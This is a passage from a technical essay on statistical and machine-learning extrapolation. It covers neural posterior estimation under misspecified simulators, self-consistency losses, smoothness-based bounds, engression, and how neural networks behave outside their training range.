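Let the prior be $\theta\sim N(0,1)$ and let the simulator add noise of the same size, $x\sim N(\theta,1)$, where the second number is the variance. By Bayes' rule the posterior is proportional to

$$e^{-\theta^2/2}\,e^{-(x-\theta)^2/2}\;\propto\;e^{-(\theta-x/2)^2}$$

which is the bell curve $N(x/2,\,1/2)$. The simulated data follow $N(0,2)$.

Because $x$ is continuous, each individual value has probability zero, so a predictor can return $N(-40,1/2)$ at $x=1$ and $N(x/2,1/2)$ everywhere else and still reach the minimum loss.

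Neural networks built from continuous functions can't make an isolated jump like that, and among continuous predictors the optimum is unique on the whole support. Suppose two continuous predictors both match the target on almost every query. The distance $g(x)$ between their answers is then also continuous. If $g(x_0)=\varepsilon>0$ at some $x_0$ in the support, then $g$ exceeds $\varepsilon/2$ throughout some neighbourhood of $x_0$. That neighbourhood has positive probability because $x_0$ is in the support, so the two predictors disagree on a set of positive probability, which contradicts the assumption. Therefore $g$ is zero on the whole support. *On the computability of conditional probability* includes this proof and traces the observation back at least to Tjur's 1974 work.

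In the Gaussian case the support is the entire line, so a continuous network that reached the minimum exactly would return the correct $N(5,1/2)$ at $x=10$, even though data beyond ±10 arise only about 1.5 times in a trillion simulations.

No real training run reaches the minimum exactly, and continuity guarantees very little about a network that is only close to it. Suppose the network's mean is off by 3 at $x=1$, more than four posterior standard deviations, and the error shrinks steadily to zero within 0.001 on either side. This predictor is continuous, and its excess loss is only 0.0013 nats. A spike a thousand times narrower would add a thousand times less loss. At $x=10$, even a wide error adds almost no loss. A network that is right between −10 and 10 and quickly falls back to $N(0,1/2)$ outside that range has an excess loss of about 0.00000000004 nats, so the problem is far worse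 for this query than for the ferry.

### Why continuity is a real assumption

The uniqueness proof helps only if the target varies continuously with the query. *On the computability of conditional probability* constructs a case in which it doesn't. A fair coin is flipped. On heads, $x$ is drawn from a list of all the fractions between 0 and 1, each with some positive probability. On tails, $x$ is drawn uniformly from the interval. The probability of heads given $x$ is 1 if $x$ is a fraction and 0 for almost every other $x$. Every interval, however short, contains both kinds of number, so the correct answer jumps everywhere and no continuous function matches it. A continuous network could get arbitrarily close to the minimum loss by returning almost 1 in tiny intervals around the most likely fractions and almost 0 elsewhere, but it could never reach that minimum.

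Ordinary instruments can produce milder versions. The weather station's barometer logs exactly 1000 hectopascals whenever it fails. The correct forecast at 1000 is the frequency of rain on mornings with a broken barometer, while at 1000.1 it is the frequency of rain at that pressure. A network whose answers vary smoothly will give nearly the same forecast for both readings.

If the likelihood is continuous, positive and bounded, as it is in many scientific models, Bayes' rule gives a continuous posterior. A simulator that adds Gaussian measurement noise to a smooth function of its parameters meets this condition, but one that reports some values exactly, as the barometer does when it fails, may not.

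Even then, simulations alone cannot establish the posterior at a chosen point. The same paper proves this by taking the joint distribution of $\theta$ and $x$ from the Gaussian case and mixing in, with a weight of one in a billion, a second process that always outputs $x=10$ and draws $\theta$ from an arbitrary distribution. The new joint distribution is almost identical to the old one, but because the old one gave the exact value 10 probability zero, the posterior at 10 is now that arbitrary distribution. A researcher with a million simulations would have almost no chance of telling the two joint distributions apart. To conclude that the posterior at 10 is $N(5,1/2)$, she has to assume something about how posteriors at neighbouring points are related, or use the formula for the likelihood.

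### Data the simulator cannot produce at all

At $x=10$ the denominator in Bayes' rule is about $4\times10^{-12}$. The numerator is similarly small, and their ratio is a well-defined posterior. When the ball is said to have flown 30 metres but no angle in the simulator sends it past 20, the ratio is 0/0. The version of Bayes' rule in *On the computability of conditional probability* uses an arbitrary distribution at such points, because any choice satisfies the definition of a conditional distribution.

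The missing posterior can be defined as a limit, but the limit depends on the measurement error assumed. Suppose the tape measure has a small error, so that a reading of 30 metres is just possible, and let the error shrink to zero. If the error is Gaussian, the posterior concentrates on the angles that throw the ball farthest. If the error follows a Cauchy distribution, which is also bell-shaped but has much heavier tails, the limiting posterior is proportional to the prior divided by $(30-d)^2$, where $d$ is the distance for that angle. Relative to the prior, an angle that throws the ball 20 metres then gets only nine times as much weight as one that drops it at the thrower's feet. Both limits describe the same simulator with a perfect tape measure, so the simulator does not determine which is right.

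In practice, researchers choose an error model and accept that the posterior depends on it. Ward, Cannon and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Neural Posterior Estimation and Statistical Model Criticism*, found that ordinary NPE became unreliable when simulator and reality differed, and proposed a variant that models the discrepancy explicitly. Such a model can give a well-defined posterior for an observation that was impossible under the simulator alone, but that posterior is for the simulator and error model combined, not for the original simulator.

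For merely improbable data like $x=10$ there is no such ambiguity, and slower methods such as Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) find the answer. MCMC samples parameter values in proportion to their posterior probability. It evaluates the likelihood at the actual observation, so it doesn't matter how rarely the simulator would have produced that observation. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) points out that MCMC remains interpretable even when the model is wrong, because with enough data its samples concentrate around the parameters that bring the model closest to the true process in KL divergence. Amortized networks lack this property. According to *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes a Python library for training them, a network can drift away from the model's posterior and return "something that reflects the training distribution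 and the network's inductive biases".

### Experiments with misspecified simulators

Statisticians call a simulator *misspecified* when it does not match the process behind the real data. To measure the effect of misspecification, they usually pick a simulator with a known exact posterior, train a network on it, and then give the network data from a slightly different process.

Cannon, Ward and Schmon ran an early benchmark of this kind in *Investigating the Impact of Model Misspecification in Neural Simulation-based Inference* (2022). In their opening example, the simulator draws 100 numbers from $N(\theta,1)$ and returns their mean and standard deviation. They added extra noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the observed numbers. They tested NPE and two related methods, one that learns the likelihood and one that learns the ratio of the likelihood to $p(x)$.

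For Gaussian data the sample mean and the sample standard deviation are independent, and the standard deviation carries no information about $\theta$. The exact posterior is therefore a narrow bell curve around the observed mean, whatever the observed standard deviation, and the network only has to ignore this second input. But simulated standard deviations nearly always lie between 0.8 and 1.2, so a network that ignores the input in that range but responds to it elsewhere has almost no extra loss. With $\sigma=2$, a typical observation has a standard deviation of 2.24. This value is within the support, but the simulator would produce one that large less than once in $10^{51}$ runs.

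All three methods were accurate without the extra noise. With $\sigma=2$ all three were badly wrong, and the posteriors from NPE and the likelihood method lay in entirely separate regions. Networks retrained from different random starts always lost a similar amount of accuracy, but the direction in which their answers moved was unpredictable. This would be expected if the training loss barely constrains the answer, which then depends on the details of the run.

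The main benchmark used three models with exact posteriors, 50 observations for each, and five levels of misspecification, starting from none. Cannon and colleagues also tried two remedies: averaging several networks trained from different starting points, and training toward flat regions of the loss, which often improves generalization. Both helped, but neither prevented failure in every case. The overall results were similar when they changed the size and type of the networks.

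Schmitt and colleagues trained a network to infer two means from 100 two-dimensional observations, then tested it under varying degrees of misspecification. They changed the centre or spread of the true means, changed the variance of the observations, or replaced some of the observations with draws from another distribution. Error in the posterior mean generally grew with the size of the change.

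How far it grew depended on how many summary numbers the network used. The network first condenses the data into these summaries and then computes the posterior from them. With two summaries, the minimum for this task, changes to the variance and contamination of the data did little harm. With four, the same changes caused much larger errors. The reason is probably the same as in the example with the standard deviation. Two summaries can hold little besides the means, so an unusual variance is lost before the second stage, which receives ordinary input. Extra summaries can take unusual values when the data are unusual, and the second stage was not trained on those values.

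The extra summaries did help Schmitt and colleagues detect the problem. They trained the network so that summaries of simulated data follow a standard bell curve, then tested whether summaries of the real data do too. With four summaries, the test detected every kind of change, but with two it missed the changes in variance and contamination. In a model of COVID-19 outbreaks, five real data sets were enough for the test to detect misspecification almost every time. Such a test is valuable because wrong posteriors can look entirely normal. In a model of human reaction times, NPE agreed closely with MCMC on clean data, but the two disagreed considerably once the data included occasional slow responses like those caused by mind wandering.

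Better networks have reduced these errors but not eliminated them. *Effortless, Simulation-Efficient Bayesian Inference using Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) repeated the two-means experiment, replacing the usual network with a large model pretrained on many kinds of tables. Both the usual network and the pretrained model became less accurate as misspecification increased, and a wrong prior reduced their accuracy more than a wrong likelihood did. The pretrained model's estimates stayed closer to the exact posterior over a wider range of settings.

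Another approach is to change the parameters used to simulate training data. *Don't Cut Corners* (2026) studied priors that confine the parameters to a box. Networks trained only on simulations from inside the box gave poor posteriors for observations near its edge. Spending part of the simulation budget on parameters outside the box brought these posteriors closer to the exact ones, because the extra simulations put training data on all sides of such an observation instead of only one.

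A related method adds artificial noise to the simulated data so that the network trains on a wider variety of queries. *MA-SBI* (2026) scores such methods by how much of the gap between ordinary NPE and an ideal reference they close. The noise method closed 97 percent of the gap on an epidemic model and 99 percent on a model of decision times, where the mismatch was small and resembled the added noise. It closed 20 percent on a harder five-parameter benchmark and scored −21 percent, worse than ordinary NPE, on a problem whose posterior has two separate peaks. Widening the training distribution seems to help with departures the researcher anticipated but to offer little protection against others.

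### Learning from data without known parameters

Log loss needs pairs, and for real data nobody knows the true parameters. Mishra and colleagues train on real data anyway by using a different consequence of Bayes' rule. Rearranged, the rule says that

$$p(x)=\frac{p(x|\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(\theta|x)}\quad\text{for every }\theta.$$

The left side does not contain $\theta$, so the right side must be the same for every $\theta$. If it varies when the network's answer $q(\theta|x)$ replaces the posterior, the answer is wrong. The *self-consistency loss* is the variance of the logarithm of this ratio over a sample of parameter values. Computing it requires the observation, the prior, the likelihood and the network's answer, and the researcher can choose any parameter values.

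The Gaussian case shows it at work. Suppose that at $x=10$ the network has the right spread but the wrong centre, and returns $N(m,1/2)$. The logarithm of the ratio is then

$$\log\frac{p(10|\theta)\,p(\theta)}{q(\theta|10)}=(10-2m)\,\theta+\text{constant}.$$

If $m=3$, this rises by 4 for each unit of $\theta$, so inserting $\theta=4$ gives a value for $p(10)$ about 55 times as large as inserting $\theta=3$. Only $m=5$ makes the ratio constant. Its logarithm's variance over parameters drawn from the network's own answer is $2(5-m)^2$, twice the KL divergence from the posterior, and gradient descent on this variance moves $m$ towards 5. The network therefore gets a strong training signal on a query that log-loss training would almost never sample, without needing to know which $\theta$ produced it.

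This is a coherence penalty like those in the previous section, but much stronger. The station had the separate probabilities of rain and wind but not their joint distribution. Here the prior and the likelihood give the whole joint distribution, and only one posterior is coherent with it. To prove this, suppose the ratio equals a constant $A$ for all $\theta$. Then $q(\theta|x)=p(x|\theta)p(\theta)/A$. Since $q$ must integrate to 1, $A$ must equal $p(x)$, so $q$ is the posterior.

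The full objective adds this term to the usual loss:

$$L(q)+w\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\log p(x|\theta)+\log p(\theta)-\log q(\theta|x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of the unlabelled data and $w$ is a weight. The same posterior minimizes both terms, so $w$ does not trade one off against the other. Mishra and colleagues prove that the combined loss is strictly proper for any $\rho$. But as with log loss, each term constrains answers only on the queries it averages over. The new term extends the guarantee from simulated data to data that $\rho$ can produce. If $\rho$ is the deployment query distribution, this includes the queries the network will receive in deployment. With 32 unlabelled data sets, the new term covers only those 32, and accuracy on other data outside the simulator's range depends on how the network generalizes.

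### What the tests found

The first test used the Gaussian case above in ten dimensions. Mishra and colleagues trained on 1,024 simulations, with 32 unlabelled observations centred on 3 in every coordinate, and tested on observations centred on values from 0 to 11. Ordinary NPE already failed at 2, where its posterior had almost no spread. About 3 percent of simulated data sets lie at least as far from the centre as such an observation, but they are scattered in all directions, and in ten dimensions hardly any will be close to it. With the self-consistency term, the posterior was nearly perfect at 2 and stayed accurate well beyond 3, far from both the simulated and the unlabelled data.

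Four unlabelled observations were enough for a clear improvement. Their location mattered more than their number. The term gave accurate answers far from the simulations only if the unlabelled data were centred at least slightly away from the simulated data. In 100 dimensions it helped considerably, but the posteriors were no longer close to perfect. In a two-dimensional comparison under a wrong prior, three other robustness methods failed, including adding noise to the training data.

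A test on real data gives a less flattering picture of generalization. The model explains yearly changes in the number of air passengers from 15 European countries to the United States, and MCMC supplied the reference posteriors. Mishra and colleagues applied the self-consistency term to data from 4, 8 or all 15 countries and measured the error in the posterior mean, averaged over all 15:

| Parameter | NPE alone | 4 countries | 8 countries | 15 countries |
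|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.079 | 0.003 | 0.014 | 0.002 |
| Effect of the previous year's change | 0.153 | 0.012 | 0.031 | 0.001 |
| Effect of household debt | 0.087 | 0.048 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| Effect of GDP per person | 0.053 | 0.046 | 0.042 | 0.003 |
| Noise level (logarithm) | 0.215 | 0.207 | 0.148 | 0.002 |

With four countries, the estimates of the first two parameters improved greatly, but the estimate of the noise level hardly changed. All five estimates became accurate only when the term covered every country in the test. Using the method this way is legitimate, because it doesn't require the true parameters and researchers can always include the data they want to analyse. But the need to include every test country suggests that the excellent results far from the training data in the Gaussian test were partly due to the simplicity of that problem, in which the correct mean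 is a linear function of the data.

The term also helped in two larger tests. In a seven-parameter model of a firing neuron, it reduced errors in the predicted voltage traces for almost all of 1,000 test data sets from outside the training range. The unlabelled data for this test came from the same simulator with a wider spread of parameters, so they extended partway into the test region. In the other test, the network removed blur from images of handwritten zeros, and the term made the reconstructions smoother and closer to the originals.

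Kucharský, Mishra and Habermann (2025), in *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency*, later used the loss to help decide which of several models fits the data best, and found that it improved robustness even under severe misspecification when the likelihood was available. *Unsupervised Continual Learning for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) applies the loss to real data sets that arrive one after another, so the range of queries the network covers can grow while it is in use.

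### Where self-consistency fails

The likelihood condition is a serious one, since many researchers use NPE because their simulator has no likelihood they can compute. They can train a second network to estimate it, but the identity then constrains the networks much less. If one network always returns the prior as its posterior and the other gives all data the same likelihood whatever the parameters, the ratio is constant and the self-consistency loss is zero, although both networks may be completely wrong. Only the ordinary loss on simulated data rules this out, and only where there are simulated data. In the Gaussian test, an estimated likelihood still gave better results than NPE alone, but larger errors than the exact likelihood, especially in the spread of the posterior.

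The choice of parameter values can also hide a mistake. Mishra and colleagues draw them from the network's current answer. If, for the ball that landed at 13 metres, the network returned only the low throws but in the right relative proportions, the ratio would be constant over every angle drawn. The variance would then be zero even though the high throws were missing. The networks in their paper give every parameter value at least a little probability, so in theory the missing peak would raise the loss, but a sample of 32 values may not include any angle from that peak.

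When Mishra and colleagues trained with the self-consistency loss alone, it often took extreme values at the start and training diverged, so they first use simulated pairs to get the network to a rough approximation of the posterior. The loss also requires fast evaluation of $q(\theta|x)$, which makes it impractical for some popular networks, such as diffusion models.

Even when the method succeeds, it matches the posterior of the assumed model, and that model may be wrong. If the real measurement noise is three times what the simulator assumes, a self-consistent network will return the same overconfident posterior as MCMC would. Cannon and colleagues leave open whether one should even want the model's posterior in such a case. The method also cannot help with the ball at 30 metres, because the likelihood is zero for every angle. That makes $p(x)$ zero too, so Bayes' rule in the form $p(x)\,q(\theta|x)=p(x|\theta)\,p(\theta)$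 reduces to $0=0$ whatever the network outputs.

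## Extending the guarantee beyond the training range by smoothness assumptions

The self-consistency loss works outside the simulator's range because researchers have formulas for the prior and the likelihood. The weather station has no formula for the chance of rain. Its training data cover pressures from 980 to 1040 hectopascals, so they don't determine the chance of rain at 1100. Narrowing it down requires an assumption about how the chance of rain changes with pressure.

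### A limit on the rate of change

A function is *Lipschitz* with constant $L$ if its value changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Let $p(x)$ be the true chance of rain at pressure $x$ and $q(x)$ the predictor's answer. Suppose both functions are Lipschitz with constant $L$ and agree at $x_0$, the nearest point of the support, which is a distance $d$ away. Then

$$|q(x)-p(x)|\le|q(x)-q(x_0)|+|p(x_0)-p(x)|\le 2Ld.$$

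The factor of 2 allows for the two functions moving in opposite directions.

With pressure in units of 100 hectopascals and $L=0.5$, the predictor is within 0.3 of the truth at 1070 hectopascals, where $d=0.3$. At 1100 the bound is 0.6, so two such predictors cannot give answers of 1 and 99 percent. At 1140, where $d=1$, the bound is 1 and rules out no answer.

The value at the edge of the range can help a little. If the chance of rain at 1040 is 0.3, both functions lie between 0 and 0.8 at 1140. If the station also assumes that the chance never rises with pressure, both lie between 0 and 0.3 at every higher pressure. This works only because probabilities cannot go below zero. *Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) shows that for functions without such limits, knowing the direction of change gives no bound.

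Both the target and the predictor must be Lipschitz. If only the target is, the predictor can still output 0.99 at 1070, and if only the predictor is, the target can jump, as it does at the failing barometer's reading. Training does not establish that either function is Lipschitz beyond the training range, because the steepest slope inside the range does not limit the slopes outside it.

Engineers can limit the predictor's slope separately. With common activation functions such as ReLU, a network's slope is at most the product of the factors by which its layers can stretch distances, so capping those factors also caps the slope. *Bridging the Gap Between Approximation and Learning* (2024) proves that for any continuous target on a unit cube, some ReLU network approximates the target closely and varies no more sharply than the target does. Ordinary training may not find that network, and engineers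 cannot check the target's slope at pressures for which they have no records.

The Lipschitz assumption also helps inside the range, where continuity alone allowed a narrow spike of error with almost no excess loss. If the predictor is off by $e$ at 1040, the error can shrink by at most $2L$ per unit of pressure, so it persists for at least $e/(2L)$ units. By Pinsker's inequality, this adds at least $e^3/(3L)$ times the density of training pressures to the excess loss, or about $1.1e^3$ for the station. An excess loss of 0.0001 therefore limits the error to about 0.045 at 1040 and 0.345 at 1070.

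### Bounds from the slopes in the data

A single constant $L$ allows the chance of rain to rise as fast as it can fall, even if every record shows it falling. In *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, Pfister and Bühlmann (2024) instead assume that the target's derivative of some chosen order stays, outside the support, between its lowest and highest values within the support. With several inputs, this must hold in every direction.

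For the first derivative, the bounds follow from one line of calculus. Take any anchor point $x_0$ in the training range $D$ and a pressure $x$ above the range. Then

$$p(x)=p(x_0)+(x-x_0)\,p'(\xi)$$

for some $\xi$ between them. The slope at $\xi$ is the only unknown, because $\xi$ may lie outside the range. Replacing it with the highest and lowest slopes in $D$ gives an upper and a lower bound. Every anchor gives valid bounds, so one can keep the tightest:

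$$\max_{x_0\in D}\Big[p(x_0)+(x-x_0)\min_D p'\Big]\le p(x)\le\min_{x_0\in D}\Big[p(x_0)+(x-x_0)\max_D p'\Big].$$

Suppose the slope at the station varies between −0.5 and −0.1 and the chance of rain at 1040 is 0.3. The chance at 1070 then lies between 0.15 and 0.27, whereas the Lipschitz assumption with $L=0.5$ allows anything from 0.15 to 0.45. Higher-order versions also use the slope at the anchor and limit how fast the slope can change.

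Pfister and Bühlmann prove that the midpoint of the bounds has the lowest worst-case expected squared error among all predictions. Here the midpoint is 0.21, which is off by at most 0.06. Minimizing the worst-case KL divergence instead gives 0.208. A station that reports the midpoint needs no separate assumption about how its predictor behaves outside the range.

If the derivative assumption is false, the interval can exclude the true value. The slope might turn positive just past 1040 and bring the chance of rain at 1070 to 0.4, and no training record would reveal it. For a probability, the first-order assumption can also be impossible to satisfy far from the data. A slope that never rises above −0.1 would make the chance of rain negative more than three units past the edge. Applying the assumption to the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, would avoid this problem because log-odds have no upper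 or lower limit.

Pfister and Bühlmann simulated piecewise linear functions built to satisfy the assumption, and left one interval out of each input's training range. With two inputs and 1,600 examples, the true upper and lower bounds coincided outside the support in 22 of 50 data sets, so in those the assumption completely determined the function there. The bounds coincide when the function has to rise across a gap by as much as the steepest observed slope allows, because only a straight line at that slope can connect the two sides. Neural networks and two other flexible methods disagreed with one another outside the support, but replacing their predictions with estimated midpoints between the bounds removed most of the disagreement.

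Pfister and Bühlmann also tested prediction intervals meant to contain 80 percent of outcomes on two real data sets. They predicted the leaf mass of trees from crown area and the age of abalone from shell measurements. When they held out whole ranges of crown area or shell length, standard methods covered too few outcomes in some ranges, while intervals built from the extrapolation bounds kept their coverage but were somewhat too wide. This is encouraging, but six of the eight held-out ranges in each data set were gaps with data on both sides. They also say that mathematical guarantees for extrapolation must rest on "uncheckable conditions".

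### Noise that reveals the function past the edge

Engression, the method of Shen and Meinshausen, gets information about the region past the edge from the random variation in the training answers. Regression models usually add noise $\eta$ after a nonlinear function, $Y=g(X)+\eta$. The training answers are then noisy values of $g$ within the training range. Engression assumes that the noise comes first:

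$$Y=g(X+\eta).$$

Similarly, if a baker never sets the dial above 200 degrees, but the oven's true temperature varies around the setting and sometimes reaches 220, some loaves will show the effect of baking at 220.

The baker never sees the true temperature, so the method must infer it from the spread of the results. Let $g(x)=x^2/2$, let the training inputs run from 1 to 2, and let the noise be symmetric with values from −1 to 1. Because $g$ is increasing over the values involved, the median answer at each input is $g(x)$, which gives $g$ on the training range. At $x=1$ the largest answers are 2. The median answer at $x=2$ is also 2, so the largest noise must be 1. The largest answers at $x=2$ are 4.5, which must be $g(2+1)$. The data therefore give $g(3)=4.5$, although no training input exceeded 2. Other percentiles give the values of $g$ between 2 and 3.

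Shen and Meinshausen prove that, with unlimited data, engression recovers $g$ up to the largest training input plus the largest noise. More noise therefore allows it to extrapolate farther. The theorem requires that

- the noise is symmetric, bounded and independent of the input,
- $g$ is smooth, nonlinear and strictly increasing or strictly decreasing, and
- the data really follow the assumed model.

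The argument relies on the whole distribution of answers at each input, so fitting only the average answer is not enough. Training uses the energy score, but the theory holds for any strictly proper score. The assumption about the noise extends the guarantee beyond the training range.

A predictor that returns distributions cannot extrapolate as far as the theorem may suggest. The data determine $g(2.5)$, which gives the median at $x=2.5$, but the largest answers there depend on $g(3.5)$, which the data do not determine. The top of the distribution is therefore uncertain as soon as $x$ passes the edge of the training range. The method also cannot help with a yes-or-no query, because the distribution of answers is a single probability and has no percentiles from which to read further values of $g$. The station could use the method to predict the amount of rain, but not whether it rains.

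If the noise comes after the function, engression tends to fit a straight line. Under its model, answers are more spread out where $g$ is steeper, so a constant spread implies a constant slope. Shen and Meinshausen prove this for a quadratic function with training data at only two inputs. For $x^2/2$ with data at 1 and 2, the fitted line gives 3.5 at $x=3$ and 14 at $x=10$, while the true values are 4.5 and 50. They consider the straight line a useful fallback because ordinary regression allows arbitrarily large errors in the same setting.

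The experiments compared engression with other methods on pairs of variables from climate science, biology, public health and other fields. Each experiment trained the methods on the lower or upper part of one variable's range and tested them on the rest, giving 590 combinations of data set, direction and cut-off. The table gives the percentage of these combinations in which a method's squared error outside the training range exceeded the best method's by more than a given amount. Settings for engression and the neural networks were chosen from the same range by cross-validation on the training data.

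| Method | More than 10% worse | More than 30% worse | More than twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engression | 28 | 12 | 3 |
| Neural network, absolute error | 44 | 22 | 9 |
| Neural network, squared error | 56 | 41 | 25 |
| Linear regression | 54 | 34 | 11 |
| Quantile regression forest | 83 | 62 | 28 |

Engression clearly did best, but this does not confirm that its noise model is right. The tests included predicting each variable from the other wherever possible, and the noise assumption fails in at least one direction unless the relationship is linear. Linear regression also beat the squared-error network by a wide margin in the last column, so many of the relationships were probably close to linear outside the training range. Some of engression's success may therefore come from its linear fallback.

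### Parametric families and analytic functions

A stronger assumption can determine the target everywhere. Suppose the chance of rain follows a logistic curve, whose log-odds form a straight line:

$$\ln\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)}=a+bx.$$

Two points determine a line, so the exact chances at two pressures determine the whole curve. If the chance is 0.5 at 980 and 0.3 at 1040, the odds fall from 1 to 3/7 over 60 hectopascals. They must fall by the same factor over the next 60, to 9/49 at 1100, a chance of 15.5 percent.

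Assuming the wrong family of curves may cause little error near the training range. A probit curve uses the cumulative probabilities of a bell curve instead of log-odds. If it passes through the same two points, it gives 14.7 percent at 1100. Between those points the two curves are almost identical. At 1010, for example, both give 39.6 or 39.7 percent.

In other cases the harm is very large. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) compared $x^2$ with the exponential $4^{x-1}$. The two are equal at 1 and 2 and similar in between, but at 10 $x^2$ is 100 and the exponential is 262,144. They generated noisy data from $x^2$ on the interval from 1 to 2 and fitted a power law and an exponential to it. The power law had an average error of 1.0 percent on that interval and 3.2 percent between 2 and 10. The exponential had an error of 3.2 percent on the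 interval and more than 9,999 percent beyond it.

The training data did favour the right family here, though only slightly. Aguilar and colleagues prove a limit on how well any test can do this. If two candidate functions differ by $\delta$ on average (in the root-mean-square sense) within the training range, and each of $n$ observations has Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, then for at least one of the two candidates the test identifies it with probability at most

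$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\delta}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. With $\delta=0.01$, $\sigma=0.2$ and 100 observations, the limit is 60 percent. With 10,000 observations it rises to 99 percent. More data from the same range can therefore separate two given candidates, but for any amount of data there are other candidates too close together to separate.

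A known period also fixes a function everywhere once the data cover one full cycle. Aguilar and colleagues trained networks on $\sin x$ between $-\pi$ and $\pi$ and tested them between $\pi$ and $3\pi$. A network that received $x$ itself had an average test error of 156 percent. An otherwise identical network that received $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ had an error of 0.3 percent, the same as on its training range. If the true function had been the ninth-degree polynomial that approximates the sine on the training range, the second network's test error would have been almost 100 percent.

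One can also assume no particular family, only that the target is *analytic*, meaning that near every point it equals the sum of its Taylor series. Polynomials, exponentials, sines and logistic curves are all analytic. If two analytic functions agree exactly on an interval, however short, they agree on the whole line. So if the target is analytic, an analytic predictor that reaches the minimum loss exactly would also be right at 1100.

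This guarantee is useless in practice because it tolerates no error at all. Take the logistic curve above and add a bump,

$$0.4\,e^{-((x-1100)/8)^2}.$$

The new curve is also analytic and stays between 0 and 1. Between 980 and 1040 it differs from the original by less than $10^{-24}$, which is too small to detect in sixteen-digit arithmetic. At 1100 it gives 55.5 percent instead of 15.5 percent. Ruling out the bump requires a further assumption, such as a limit on the slope. If the target is not analytic, even exact agreement on the training range does not constrain the target beyond it, since the target may follow one logistic curve up to 1040 and a different one afterwards.

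### What neural networks do by default

Most networks train without an explicit assumption about queries outside the training range, but their architecture and training still favour some answers over others. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied networks with the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network computes a function made of linear pieces, so it must eventually become linear in every direction. They found that this happens almost immediately outside the training data, where straight lines fitted to the predictions explained over 99 percent of the variation. They also proved a rate of convergence to linear predictions for very wide two-layer networks trained in very small steps on squared error.

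These networks therefore failed to extrapolate quadratic and periodic targets. They could extrapolate linear targets, but only if the training data extended in every direction from the origin. They did so badly when some inputs were always positive or never varied.

For a yes-or-no predictor, the linear part is usually the log-odds, which a final step converts to a probability. A ReLU network for the weather station would continue the log-odds in a straight line past 1040, much as the logistic family does. This would be correct if the true curve were logistic. If the chance of rain levels off at 10 percent instead, the network's predicted chance will keep falling toward zero as the pressure rises.

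Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) argue in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* that networks with tanh or sigmoid activations, which level off at both ends, instead approach a constant exponentially fast outside the training interval. In their experiments, combining subnetworks of different depths reduced the error on a sine curve from 1.17 to 0.08, but increased it from 0.0018 to 0.0076 on a tanh curve, which does level off.

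In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of network on $x^2$ between −3 and 3. The ReLU network continued roughly along the tangent at the edge, which gives 27 at $x=6$ instead of 36. The sigmoid network levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Of 15 networks using GELU, a smooth activation common in language models, 14 grew in both directions. GELU is flat on one side and linear on the other, and these networks grew both ways because they contained units facing each way. One of them returned about 1,100 at 200 and 1,180 at −200, where the true value is 40,000.

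Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that when inputs are high-dimensional, a network's predictions on unfamiliar ones often drift instead towards the best constant answer, the one that minimizes training loss if the network has to ignore its input. For a classifier trained with log loss, this is the frequency of each label in the training data. They saw the drift on eight datasets, one of them text, and with three losses. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the output depended mostly on the network's fixed terms, which together came close to the best constant answer. Some inputs did not follow the pattern, including adversarial ones, which are designed to mislead a network.

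According to Rocha and colleagues, the two patterns occur in different settings. Unbounded outputs tend to diverge in networks with few inputs and no normalization. In large classifiers, normalization and the final conversion to probabilities prevent this. At the weather station, a model that drifted towards a constant would predict the overall frequency of rain, which is cautious but unrelated to the chance of rain at 1100.

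Neither pattern is reliable enough to replace an assumption about the target. In *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026), a network trained on handwritten digits recognized most printed digits fairly well, but not 6, 7 and 9. The average behaviour of networks on a new kind of input may therefore be a poor guide to a particular query, and retraining the same network can change its answer to that query.

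### Distance between queries in words

Every bound above needs a numerical distance between the training queries and the new one. Pressures have an obvious distance between them, but questions in English do not. One option is to count the words that differ. "Will the ferry sail on time?" and "Will the ferry not sail on time?" differ by one word, and their correct answers are 0.9 and 0.1. The Lipschitz constant must then be at least 0.8 per word, so the bound at a distance of one word is at least 1.6, which exceeds 1 and so rules nothing out. "Is tomorrow's crossing going to leave as scheduled?" shares almost no words with the first question but has the same answer. For the negated question, coherence gives a much tighter constraint than any distance does.

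Another option is to measure distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a network converts text. Under a Lipschitz assumption, queries with similar embeddings have similar correct answers. Engineers can check this for queries whose answers they know, but for unsampled queries it remains a strong assumption, because the network learned its embeddings from the training queries.

Even with numerical inputs, distance to the nearest training example can be a poor guide to accuracy. If the answer depends only on the first of several inputs, a query can be far from the training data in all the others without any loss of accuracy. Pfister and Bühlmann compared this distance with the gap between their upper and lower bounds, using test points of which half lay inside the support. When they ranked the points by distance, errors rose sharply after the first 50 percent. When they ranked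 them by the gap, errors stayed low for about 75 percent of the points, including many outside the support. But computing the gap requires derivatives, which text doesn't have. Their method allows categorical inputs, such as the sex of an abalone, only if the training data include every category. A question about a subject absent from training is more like a new category than a slight increase in a numerical input such as pressure.

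Kang and colleagues used a measure that works for text. They trained a small classifier to tell the new inputs from the training inputs and recorded its confidence, from 0.5 when the two sets look the same to 1 when it separates them perfectly. This score describes a whole set of queries instead of a single one, and it measures how easily the classifier can distinguish them from the training inputs. If users typed the training questions in capital letters, the classifier could separate the two sets perfectly even though every correct answer was unchanged.

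## Networks with equal scores that answer differently on new kinds of input

Bounds based on smoothness rarely apply to questions in words, so for language models we have to test trained networks. One way is to train many copies of the same network, changing only random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. If the copies score equally well on ordinary test questions but answer a new kind of question differently, training has not determined those answers.

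### One hundred copies of BERT

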